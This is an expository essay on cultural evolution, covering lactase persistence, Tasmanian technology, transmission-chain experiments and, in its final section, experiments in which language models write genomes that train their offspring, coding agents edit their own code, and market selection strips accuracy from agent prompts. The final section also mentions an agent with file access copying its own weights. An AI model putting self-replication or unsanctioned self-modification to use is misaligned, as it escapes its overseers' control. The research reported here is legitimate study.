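In the usual account, people began to keep cattle, sheep and goats for milk. Adults with a genetic variant that let them digest lactose then got more nourishment from the milk, so they had more surviving children, who inherited the variant. As the variant spread, dairying became more worthwhile and spread further. Waring and Wood cite this as a case in which a genetic trait and a cultural trait each increased the advantage of the other.

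In 2022 a team led by the chemist Richard Evershed tested this story in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. They mapped milk use over 9,000 years with about 7,000 residues of animal fat from ancient pottery, and tracked the variant in the DNA of more than 1,700 ancient people. Europeans were using milk thousands of years before the variant became common, around 1000 BC. The team found that the variant did not spread faster at the times and places where people used more milk. Data on living Britons also counted against the story, because people without the variant drank about as much milk as people with it and were hardly less healthy.

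Evershed's team suggested that the variant mattered mainly in emergencies. A healthy adult who cannot digest lactose may get cramps and diarrhoea from milk, but diarrhoea can kill someone who is starving or already ill. Signs of famine and of crowded settlements, where disease spreads, predicted the variant's rise better than milk use did. But these signs are indirect, with famine inferred from falls in population, so the explanation is less secure than the evidence against the old one.

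Milk use remains part of the new account, because nobody benefits from digesting lactose in a society without milk. Herders created the conditions in which a gene became useful, and genetic selection then strongly favored it, so the case doesn't fit a simple contest between culture and genes. In other places people relied on a cultural solution. Mongolian herders live largely on dairy products although few of them have lactase persistence, and fermenting milk removes much of its lactose.

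### Tools that nobody could invent alone

Human groups depend on knowledge that took generations to build up. *The cultural evolution of technology* uses the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada as an example. Their technology was simple by Arctic standards, but no individual could have invented all of it. Sir John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the 1840s, and his whole crew died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. The sailors didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or build snow houses, as the Inuit did. Inherited differences between British and Inuit bodies are an unlikely explanation for the deaths.

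Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that such knowledge can also disappear if too few people share it. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the several thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. Older archaeological layers contain bone tools and fish remains, but later ones do not.

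Henrich explained this with the Price equation. Suppose everyone in a population of N learners tries to copy its most skilled member. That person has all the cultural descendants, so selection raises average skill. Most learners fall short of their model, however, so transmission lowers it. Henrich wrote α for the amount by which a typical learner falls short and β for how widely the results vary. The change in average skill is then approximately

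Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The last term grows with N because a larger population is more likely to include someone who, by luck or insight, does better than the model. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). That threshold is about 620 learners for a craft with an α/β of 7, and about 1,670 for a harder craft with a ratio of 8. A population of 1,000 would therefore get better at the easier craft and gradually lose the harder one.

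Critics dispute both the model and the Tasmanian case. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that people rarely learn from the best expert in the whole population, and that hunter-gatherers' tools tend to vary more with their environment than with their population size. Some of the tools that Tasmanians lacked may have been invented on the mainland after the separation, in which case the Tasmanians never lost them. Dwight Read had earlier argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their way of life. Supporters of the population theory can point to Oceania, where, as Waring and Wood note, islands with more people had more complex technology.

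Tasmania is a single case, so it can't settle the question of population size. Many conditions there changed after the seas rose, and nobody can rerun the last 10,000 years with a larger population. The Inuit case is enough to establish that humans depend on culture, but they depend on genes as well. The sailors died because they lacked knowledge, but anyone with that knowledge still needs inherited organs such as lungs to survive.

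### Is culture replacing genes?

Waring and Wood have made the most ambitious academic case for something close to Hanson's claim. They believe humans are partway through a major evolutionary transition, in which separate units combine into a larger one, as single cells once combined into animals. They think culture is gradually replacing genes as the main system of inheritance. Because culture varies more between groups than genes do, they expect selection to shift from acting mainly on individuals to acting mainly on cultural groups.

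They set out the mechanism in more detail in a preprint of a paper that the journal *BioScience* published in 2025. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, adapt an equation that animal breeders use:

ΔZ = h²S / G

ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that people inherit, through genes or learning. S is how far the parents favoured by selection differ from the average, and G is the time between generations. A human genetic generation takes two or three decades, while someone can learn a trick and teach it within a minute. If h² and S were the same for both systems and a custom took one year to pass on, it would change 25 times as fast as a genetic trait with a 25-year generation. Nobody has good general figures for h² and S in culture, so the equation makes culture's speed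 advantage plausible but doesn't measure it.

Waring and Wood divide the transition into three stages. At first genes limit how much culture people can acquire. Then the two reinforce each other, as bigger brains make more learning possible and useful learning favours bigger brains. Finally culture solves problems before genetic selection can respond, which they call cultural pre-emption. Caesarean sections, one of their examples, save mothers and babies who would otherwise have died, so natural selection no longer removes the inherited traits that make birth difficult, and daughters born this way are slightly more likely to need the operation themselves.

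They estimate that humans have only recently entered the third stage and are far from completing it. They also acknowledge in their preprint that genotype "still plays an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits". If they are right, culture was already an important force hundreds of thousands of years ago, but Hanson dates its dominance much too early.

Hanson's wording in Quillette raises a further question, because he defines "genes" as whatever parts of a person code for behaviour and then says that most of them are in culture. That is a claim about how much information each system holds. Waring and Wood propose an index, T_P, that comes close to measuring this:

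T_P = cultural share / (cultural share + genetic share)

Each share is the proportion of the differences between people that the system explains. They give no value for T_P, and because it is based on differences between people, it can't measure what they all depend on. Suppose that cultural differences, including differences in schooling, account for 20% of the variation in how well people read and genes for 30%, so that T_P is 0.4. If the state then gives everyone the same good schooling, the cultural variation might drop to a quarter of what it was while the genetic variation stays the same. T_P would fall to about 0.14, even though more people would owe their reading to culture.

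Ancient DNA is a more direct check on whether genetic evolution has faded. *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation*, a 2024 preprint from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, used the genomes of 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years and of 6,510 living people. Ali Akbari and colleagues looked for variants whose frequency kept rising or falling by more than migration and chance would explain. They found 347 places in the genome with an estimated probability of selection above 99%. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, a harmful reaction to gluten, rose in frequency from near zero to about 20% in 4,000 years. A variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis became more common for a while and then declined.

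This is strong evidence that culture had not stopped genetic selection by the time of the first farmers. Culture may still have caused much of that selection, since farming changed what people ate and crowded settlements changed which diseases they caught. The evidence also provides little information about the effect of modern medicine, which arrived at the very end of the period. The preprint's findings about complicated traits such as test scores are harder to interpret, because researchers measured the links between genes and those traits in modern societies.

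### When fewer children means more imitators

Fertility decline is the clearest case of a cultural practice spreading even though the people who adopt it have fewer children. In the Italian example, the small-family habit would die out if every daughter copied her mother. Even keeping it at half the population would require three in ten daughters from five-child families to switch to it in every generation. Far more than that switched in Italy, and later in most of the world.

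Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, argues in On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) that the spread of ideas competes with the spread of genes, because time and money that people spend on raising children are not available for learning and teaching. When people lived in small groups and learned mostly from relatives, ideas that reduced the number of children tended to die out with the families that held them. Now people learn mostly from outsiders, and an idea can spread widely even if it leaves its holders childless. Tyler compares such ideas to parasites and rejects Hanson's description of low fertility as cultural "drift", because biologists use that word for change without selection.

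Many economists explain the same decline without any such competition. The economist Gary Becker argued that parents choose between having more children and spending more on each. As industry raised the rewards of schooling, parents had reason to have fewer children and educate them better. As women's wages rose, time spent on childcare also meant giving up more income. On this account, couples respond separately to new conditions and don't need to copy anyone. If each family is treated as the descendant of its earlier self, the whole fall in fertility then belongs in the Price equation's transmission term, and none of it is cultural selection.

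Both sides can cite natural experiments. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange studied a campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1910. Hookworm seldom killed children but made it harder for them to learn, so treating it raised the value of schooling without greatly changing how many survived. Fertility fell more where hookworm had been more common, as Becker's theory predicts. In Brazil, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that women had fewer births once their area could receive a television network whose soap operas mostly showed women with one child or none. Parents there were also more likely to name babies after the characters, which is hard to explain without imitation.

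The two explanations can work together. Better schools and wages might have made women willing to adopt small families while these were still rare, as Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model requires, and imitation could then have spread the practice. Tyler's idea is weaker as a complete explanation, because cities, schools and newspapers expanded people's contacts at the same time as they changed the costs and benefits of children. A correlation between modern life and small families alone therefore supports Tyler's idea no more than Becker's.

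If Tyler is even partly right, culture has prevailed over biological reproduction in this case, at least for several generations. That supports the strongest reading of "drives", but it also creates a difficulty for Hanson, who Tyler complains talks about "descendants" without saying whether he means cultural or genetic lineages. The more often the two conflict, the less one can infer about a person's interest in one from their interest in the other.

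### Ancestry and learning travel together

Children usually get their genes and their first customs from the same people, so it is hard to tell from field data which one is responsible for what they do. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli studied women born in the United States to immigrant families. Women whose families came from high-fertility countries had more children, although they all lived under American institutions. This is good evidence that something besides the economy affects fertility. What the women learned from their parents is probably part of the explanation, but the genes they inherited could be too.

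The same problem affects comparisons between countries. *Ancestry, Language and Culture* finds that populations with more distant ancestry tend to differ more in their values, and earlier European research found the same pattern after allowing for language and geography. Populations that separated longer ago have had more time to develop different customs as well as different DNA, so genetic distance is partly a measure of how long their ancestors have been learning separately. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that genes cause the differences in values.

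When a television signal or a health campaign reaches some places before others, researchers can sometimes use the difference in timing to help identify what changed people's behaviour. But they seldom learn whom each person copied, and without that information they can't tell how much of the change came from selection and how much from transmission. Controlled studies of learning can record who copied whom, because the experimenter decides what each participant sees.

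## Laboratory experiments on how culture is passed on

In a transmission chain, the first participant learns something from the experimenter, the second learns from what the first produces, and so on. Each step counts as a generation, although it may last only a few minutes. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported the first such study in 1932.

Running several chains side by side tests for heredity. If people inherit something from those before them, the chains should stay different rather than converge on whatever comes naturally with the task. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) describes a clear example by Horner and colleagues, who showed a chimpanzee or a child one of two ways to open a puzzle box. Others then learned in chains of up to ten, each watching the one before. The last in the chain still opened the box the way the first had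 been shown. But the box had only two solutions, which worked equally well, so the technique could not improve.

### Paper planes and spaghetti towers

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, chose tasks with more room for improvement. Ten chains of ten people made paper planes, and another ten chains of ten built towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay. Each participant watched others for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, so there were usually two people watching and two building. Participants could talk to each other, and the finished planes stayed on display with the distances they had flown written beside them.

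The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth planes 7.1 metres. Each person built only one plane, so practice can't explain the improvement. Tower height rose from 34 to 53 centimetres, though the statistical evidence for that increase was weaker.

Caldwell and Millen also asked outsiders to rate how alike the designs looked in photographs, on a scale from 1 to 7. Planes from the same chain scored 3.34 on average, and planes from different chains scored 3.09. For towers, the averages were 3.37 and 2.72. Planes made close together in a chain were also more alike than those made far apart, as one would expect from descent with modification. So there was some heredity, but not much, and the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

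Planes in different chains also became more alike over time. Caldwell and Millen interpret this as convergent evolution, in which separate chains arrive at the same good designs. But *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* points out that most people have made paper planes before, so some participants may have remembered a good design instead of learning it in the room. Even a design learned in the room had no single parent, because a builder in the middle of a chain could meet six others and inspect all the earlier planes.

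Paper planes are also easy to copy, because the fold marks show how the maker did it. Harder tasks may require more than studying the finished object. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which participants built weight-bearing devices from clay and reeds. The devices improved over the generations when people could imitate the builder's actions, but not when they saw only the finished object. The second group also had no information about how well earlier devices had worked, so the lack of imitation may not fully explain the difference. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* summarises work by Caldwell and colleagues, who found that people could learn simple knots by observation but needed teaching to pass on complex ones.

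### Languages that nobody designed

Kirby, Cornish and Smith tested whether a language could become better organised without anyone trying to organise it. They made up 27 random words for 27 pictures, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. The first participant studied about half of the pairs and then tried to name all 27 pictures. These answers became the language for the next participant, who again studied only about half of it. Nobody knew that the words came from another participant, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had not studied.

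The researchers measured errors by counting the letter changes, additions and removals needed to turn one word into another, then adjusting for length. Identical words score 0, completely different words score 1, and "tupin" and "tupim" score 0.2. Across four chains of ten people, the average error between one generation and the next fell by 0.75. Towards the end of some chains, participants reproduced the whole language perfectly, including the half they had never seen.

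They could do this because the languages had become simple. After ten generations, the four chains had 2, 4, 5 and 4 words left. In one chain, "tuge" meant anything that moved horizontally, "poi" meant anything that moved in a spiral, and the words for bouncing things depended on their shape. Such a language is easy to learn but not very useful, since it has the same word for a red square and a blue one if both move horizontally.

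In a second experiment, if one word stood for several pictures, the researchers let the next learner study it with only one of them. The final languages now had between 12 and 23 words, and errors still fell, by 0.43. In one chain, the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and motion, so a learner could name a new picture by combining parts they already knew. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* reports that structure also evolved in another species, so the effect may not need specifically human abilities.

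Whether this was selection depends on whether whole languages or single words are treated as the parents. Each participant had exactly one successor, so whole languages all had the same fitness, and the Price equation assigns the entire change to transmission. Among single words, however, "tuge" left many descendants while most of the original words left none, which looks a lot like selection.

### Sperber's test of copying

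The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a series of almost identical items can each cause the next without anyone having copied anything. A blog post, *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), quotes his three requirements for B to be a copy of A. In plainer words, they are:

1. A helped cause B.
2. B resembles A in the respects that matter.
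3. The process that produced B took the information that makes it resemble A from A itself.

Sperber illustrates this with a thought experiment about drawing from memory. People would reproduce a random scribble badly but a five-pointed star very well, because they would recognise the star and draw the one they already know. Seeing the star would cause them to draw a similar one, but their knowledge of what a star looks like came from somewhere else, so they would be rebuilding the star rather than copying it.

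An experimenter could check this by making one arm of the star too short. The next person has copied the star if they also draw a short arm, and rebuilt it if they draw a regular star. Rebuilding removes the short arm in one step, so a chain of rebuilt stars can be very stable. But selection can't act on such a chain, because no variation in the stars is passed on.

One objection in the blog post is that people must have copied a star when they first learned the shape. That is fair, but it makes some star from childhood the parent of the new drawing, and the star in front of the participant only a reminder. According to the post, people do take some things from the drawing they see, such as the use of a dark line on a pale surface. One could add that they take the choice of shape, since people who see a star draw a star and people who see a square draw a square. So there may be no heredity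 in how long the arms are but a lot in which shape people draw.

Sperber thought that much of culture spreads by inference. Grammar is a good example, since children work out its rules from the speech around them. The experiments with artificial languages suggest that inference does not rule out inheritance. A participant who gave the right word for a picture they had not been trained on cannot have copied that pairing. They worked it out from a rule, such as that "tuge" goes with horizontal movement. The information for the rule came from the previous participant's words, and a participant in another chain would have learned a different rule, so the rule seems to pass Sperber's test even though the pairing does not.

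Hanson's definition of a descendant contains only the first two requirements, so he would have to count the redrawn star as a descendant of the one that prompted it. Hodgson and Knudsen would not, because they require information to pass from one thing to the other. Their standard is better for applying the theory of selection, because heredity requires information from the parent.

Some causes of cultural attraction lie outside people's minds. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, give the example of dry stone walls, which people build in similar ways around the world. No two stones are alike, so a builder can't simply repeat what a teacher did, but gravity and the shapes of the stones push everyone towards the same technique. Whether a language has separate words for blue and green also depends partly on its speakers' exposure to ultraviolet light and whether they live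 near large bodies of water. Miton, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Motor constraints influence cultural evolution of rhythm*, tested a physical cause with chains of drummers, varying the distance between the drums and the order in which people had to hit them.

### Can selection work when copying is poor?

Sperber and his allies Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer concluded that selection has little influence on culture, because people copy inaccurately and attraction overwhelms its effects. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted for the sake of argument that copying is poor and attraction strong, but showed with mathematical models that the conclusion still does not follow.

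One of their models scores beliefs about the moon from 0, meaning that it is a conscious being with moods and goals, to 1, meaning that it is just a big rock. In-between beliefs are possible but hard to keep in mind, so learners drift towards whichever end is easier to reach from what they observed. Suppose that each learner ends up half as far from that end as the person they learned from. A belief of 0.5 that drifts towards 0 will then be below 0.02 after five rounds, and soon nearly everyone is at one end or the other.

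Henrich and Boyd then add a weak force of selection by making people at 1 5% more likely to be imitated than people at 0. If 40% of the population starts on the rock side, that view reaches 90% in only about 53 rounds. Attraction determined which beliefs were available, and selection determined which one spread. Attraction also helped selection by turning a range of vague beliefs into two distinct alternatives that learners reproduce reliably.

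This works only if there are at least two attractors and learners never cross from one to the other. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that attraction is a matter of probability, so both forces affect the outcome. Suppose, in the same example, that 2% of those who learn from a rock-believer come away thinking the moon is alive, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The rock view then stops spreading at 58% of the population. If 10% make that mistake, the rock view dies out, despite its advantage in being imitated. I think treating attraction as probabilistic is more realistic, and it makes the dispute about how strong each force is in a given case.

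Henrich and Boyd's other main argument is that copying the majority limits the effect of learning errors. Suppose that everyone follows practice A, the only alternative is B, and learners mistake one for the other a fifth of the time. If each learner copies one person, A's share falls to 80% in the next generation, then to 68% and 61%, and ends up near 50%, as it would if people chose at random. If each learner instead watches ten people and adopts whatever seems most common, they will misread about two of the ten, which is seldom enough to change the majority. About 98% of learners then adopt A, and the share stays close to that level.

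The correction works only if learners see several people and follow the majority, which was impossible in the artificial-language chains, where each learner had only one predecessor. The errors also have to be scattered, because if a strong attractor makes more than half of learners mistake A for B, following the apparent majority makes things worse. Conformity also holds back anything rare, including improvements, so selection must be strong to overcome it. In Henrich and Boyd's example, people with the better practice are twice as successful as the rest. They think selection on culture is often that strong, since innovations tend to spread in decades rather than millennia.

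### Learning from one person or several

Henrich's equation for the Tasmanian case implies that having five people to choose from and copying the best, instead of having only one person to copy, should add about 1.6β to the change in skill each generation, where β is the spread in learners' results.

Muthukrishna and colleagues studied how skills such as tying complicated knots passed along chains of learners. In some chains each newcomer learned from one person, and in others five newcomers could learn from five people. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the chains with five people to learn from did markedly better.

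More models do not always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which 543 students built paper planes, either alone or in chains of eight generations with one, two or four models. The task may partly explain the difference, since a student can make a decent plane without help but probably can't improvise a complicated knot. The equation also assumes that learners copy the best model, but someone looking at four planes might combine features that do not work together.

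How a group's members are connected also affects what the group can make. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and computer-controlled learners build virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than anyone could alone in the same time, and did best when they were large but only partly connected. One plausible reason is that people who can all see each other's work settle on the same solution too early.

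*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews evidence that solutions can improve over generations even if learners don't understand why they work, as long as people selectively copy the successful ones. This is close to Darwin's process, with learners' choices taking the place of hunger and predators.

But people may not keep a good solution that goes against their habits. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a chain experiment with a planning task in which people tend to give up too early on routes that begin with a loss. Some chains included an algorithm without this bias. People who learned from it did better, but later generations lost the gain. People also copied the algorithm less often than they copied humans who had done about equally well. So a machine's solution can disappear from a human lineage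 even when it is better than what people were already doing.

### From ten generations to ten thousand years

Ten generations are too few to measure how long a lineage lasts. Suppose one custom has a 99% chance of surviving each step and another has a 95% chance. After ten steps, the first survives in 90% of chains and the second in 60%. With only four chains, an experimenter could easily fail to tell them apart. Over 400 human generations, or roughly ten thousand years, the first would survive in about 2% of lineages and the second in almost none. Real customs can last longer if people correct one another's mistakes, but a short chain of individuals doesn't include that correction.

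The volunteers also bring a great deal of culture with them. Kirby's participants were adults who spoke at least one language, so their habits may have influenced the structure that emerged. The experiments show that passing a language on can make it more structured, but not that the first human languages became structured in this way. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* urges caution about simplified simulations for similar reasons. The advantage of laboratory experiments is that researchers can change one condition at a time.

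These chains also measure heredity better than fitness. In the language experiments, every participant got a successor, however badly they had learned. Outside the laboratory, even a faithfully copied language can lose all its learners because its speakers move to a city or a conqueror bans it from schools.

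## Experiments with programs and language models that reproduce

In software, unlike in the language experiments with people, the number of successors can depend on what a program does, and the computer can log every copy and every copying error. Researchers can therefore build Lewontin's conditions into a system one at a time and see whether evolution follows.

### Programs that compete for memory

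In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held short programs that copied themselves. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and random changes to their instructions supplied variation. When memory filled, Tierra deleted old programs and those that had made many errors. Ray wrote these rules, but he did not score the programs or choose which ones reproduced.

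Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Shorter programs took less time to copy, and soon one with only 45 appeared. This parasite had lost the routine for copying itself and used a neighbour's instead. The neighbour's routine made the copy, but the copy's instructions came from the parasite, so the parasite was its parent. Viruses reproduce in much the same way. Parasites could not take over completely, because they needed hosts nearby. Resistant hosts evolved later, and so did programs that exploited the parasites.

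### A language model that trains its offspring

Tierra's programs could read their own instructions, but a language model usually has no access to its weights when it writes. The weights are the large set of numbers, acquired in training, that it uses to predict the next piece of a text.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, got around this with an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself that serves two purposes. The machine follows the description to build its offspring, and it also copies the description into them. In Hintze's experiments the description is a text, which he calls the genome, and each generation has three stages:

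1. A small language model receives a fixed prompt and writes out its genome one character at a time.
2. The surrounding software runs the genome as a program. The program builds a new, untrained network and trains it to reproduce the same text.
3. The new model receives the same prompt and writes out its own genome.

Mutations arise because the software draws each character at random, using the probabilities the model gives to every possible next character. After good training the right character is almost certain, but the first genome was 1,791 characters long. If one character in 5,000 went wrong, about three copies in ten would contain at least one error. The next model trains on the copied text, including any errors, so they can be inherited.

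An AI agent with access to its own files could reproduce more simply by copying the file that holds its weights. But such a copy is exact, like that of a computer virus that never changes, and leaves selection no variation to act on. Hintze therefore used the surrounding software to prevent offspring from copying their parent's file. The experiment ran in a sealed environment without network access.

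He followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring from each model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 had fatal errors, because nearly every character in the genome was working code. One error changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the surrounding software couldn't find it.

This lineage had variation, but no variant survived to pass anything on. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which computers ignore when they run a program. One offspring had "evs." where its parent had "ever". All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 children of one of those children.

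### Selection for better copying

To test selection, Hintze needed an ancestor with room to improve, so he built one that made exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. Its genome contained 48 lines that together set features of the network, such as its size and how fast it learned. Errors in those lines changed the features slightly without breaking the program.

A hundred of these models then competed. Each had 40 units of computing, used some to train itself, and produced one offspring for each whole unit left over. The ancestor used 15.6 units and so had 24 offspring. The software pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Models could therefore gain an advantage by using less computing for training or by copying accurately.

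For the first few generations, only about a tenth of the population could reproduce, but by generation 16, models made exact copies 92% of the time. Two mutations were responsible, and all 88 working models in the last generation had both. Each mutation had joined two lines of code, which disabled them. One made the network wider, and the other made it learn faster. Bourrat's simulations had already suggested that selection can produce reliable heredity, and in this experiment it did so in working language models.

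In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents by how little training they used. A mutant that had barely trained its network filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The mutant therefore fails Hanson's requirement that descendants share the tendency to have descendants.

Hintze also added material to three lineages to see what they would keep. He tested several children at each step and continued from the best one.

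- One genome contained 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game, where the aim is to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze selected for the score, and the lineage went from 47.5% to a perfect game in 107 steps.
- Another contained 100 facts, which had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, errors had crept into 26 of them, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.
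- The third contained a short story. It lost its title and some of its words and shrank by about 40%. Chance may not explain all of this, since a shorter genome costs less to copy and Hintze was selecting partly for cost.

The game shows that these lineages can adapt to a task, but the language model did little to speed up adaptation, because the same procedure worked about as fast when an ordinary program mutated the 64 letters. The genome in this experiment also included code that deliberately introduced errors into only those letters. Hintze expects that adaptation would have been much slower without this code.

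Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the ancestral genomes of these lineages under Hintze's direction, so none of the lineages arose by itself. When Hintze asked nine leading models to write such a genome, five wrote one that worked for at least two generations.

### Why accurate copying can stop evolution

Hintze discusses five ways a language model could reproduce. Researchers have tested four of them, which differ in cost and in what the offspring inherit.

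| Way of reproducing | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | All the weights | None | Copying a file | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| Training on a genome | The text | Errors in writing it | Training a small model | Copying improves under selection |
| Copying the weights with changes | The altered weights | Random changes | Copying a file | Populations die out, freeze or stall |
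| Teaching | The text and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing | Days of computing | The text survives better than the knowledge |

Copying the weights with random changes looks like the best of these methods, because it takes little computation and still provides variation. In this experiment, the model wrote a program that copied its weights and altered a few of them. The program also contained instructions for the block game, and better players had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The working models improved only from 50% to between 57% and 60%.

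At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve populations survived because they stopped mutating. In each of them, a two-character change had turned the line that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer skips, so every child from then on was identical to its parent.

Such a change spreads because perfect copying helps immediately, while variation may not help until much later, if at all. Suppose that mutations kill one in ten of a model's offspring, while a model that never mutates loses none. The non-mutating kind then has 10 surviving offspring for every 9 of the mutating kind. If it starts at 1% of the population, it will reach 90% in about 65 generations, unless a useful mutation appears in the mutating kind first.

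When only one variant is left and it copies itself perfectly, both terms of the Price equation are zero. Fitness can't covary with a trait that everyone shares, and offspring don't differ from their parents. Organisms never reach this point, because more accurate copying takes more resources and because selection is too weak to remove the last few errors. For software, a perfect copy usually takes the fewest resources to make.

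Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving no offspring to any model identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out.

Hintze concludes that evolution in such replicators may limit itself. The argument is sound for closed populations like his. But a frozen lineage that met outsiders might lose to one that had kept mutating and found something better, and people could add variation by editing the models. The result also comes from very small networks in which most of the text was fragile code. Hintze suggests that a lineage could escape the problem by the fifth way of reproducing, in which it copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy on texts that it inherits and varies, but he has not tested this.

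Teaching is the only one of these methods that Hintze tried on a model with general knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards at 0.6 billion weights. The child started with random weights and learned from text that its parent generated. After training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it could usually write a working genome, but its lead over random guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Producing the child took about two days on a data-centre chip. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better-trained children would take four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. He expects each further generation to lose more, because chains of learners tend to drift towards whatever is easy to learn.

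### Agents that compete on benchmarks

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Its name combines Darwin's with that of the Gödel machine, an older theoretical system that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the newer system replaces proof with testing.

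According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an agent from an archive edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it is good enough. Older agents stay available as parents, so the archive grows into a branching family tree. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent partly by its descendants. This is closer to biological fitness, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

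The offspring inherit the parent's code and vary because the parent edits it. These edits are far from the blind variation of Campbell's slogan, because the language model proposes changes it predicts will help. Hintze points out that in such systems the language model produces the mutations but does not itself reproduce.

People control selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine by choosing the benchmarks and writing the rules, so it is closer to dog breeding than to Tierra. An agent that does badly on the benchmarks is unlikely to be chosen as a parent, even if it would be useful elsewhere. The agents can change their own code but not the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. The developers left the ability to change those rules for future work, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions a later system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can also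 be changed.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when the test is wrong. In each generation of the model, one of two actions succeeds and only the individuals who chose it reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if its members divide between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Suppose one action succeeds 80% of the time, but the test rewards a lineage for choosing it 60% of the time. A lineage that settles at 60% grows about 9% more slowly per generation than it could. Searching through more variants only makes it reach 60% sooner. Natural selection among lineages can eventually correct the mistake because it acts on actual reproduction, but this may take a long time.

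### A market in arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used bankruptcy instead of a benchmark to select among agents. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds, and in each round every agent had to do a long calculation with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a question.

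Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, it lost 500 for each wrong answer, so it had to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' software copied one of the five most profitable agents, had the language model rewrite the copy's prompt with some variation, and replaced the bankrupt agent with the result. The agents did not know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

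| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money and mistakes carried no charge, accuracy collapsed. The model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working, so agents that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents. The market removed agents that wrote a lot, which also removed the accurate ones. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between accuracy and fitness was negative. Some of the surviving prompts included an instruction to be "a silent calculator" or the words "silence is mandatory".

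In the third condition, the software removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random, so no prompt had an advantage. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, but the language model may also tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. Such a tendency would belong in the transmission term, and it may also explain part of the improvement in the market with fines.

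The difference between the two rises doesn't measure the effect of selection, because the market with fines replaced an average of only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the random condition, which gave rewriting fewer chances to improve the prompts. The collapse in the other market is clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy fell even though any bias in the rewriting would have raised it.

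The family trees fit this reading. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. This did not happen in any run with random replacement, where an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived.

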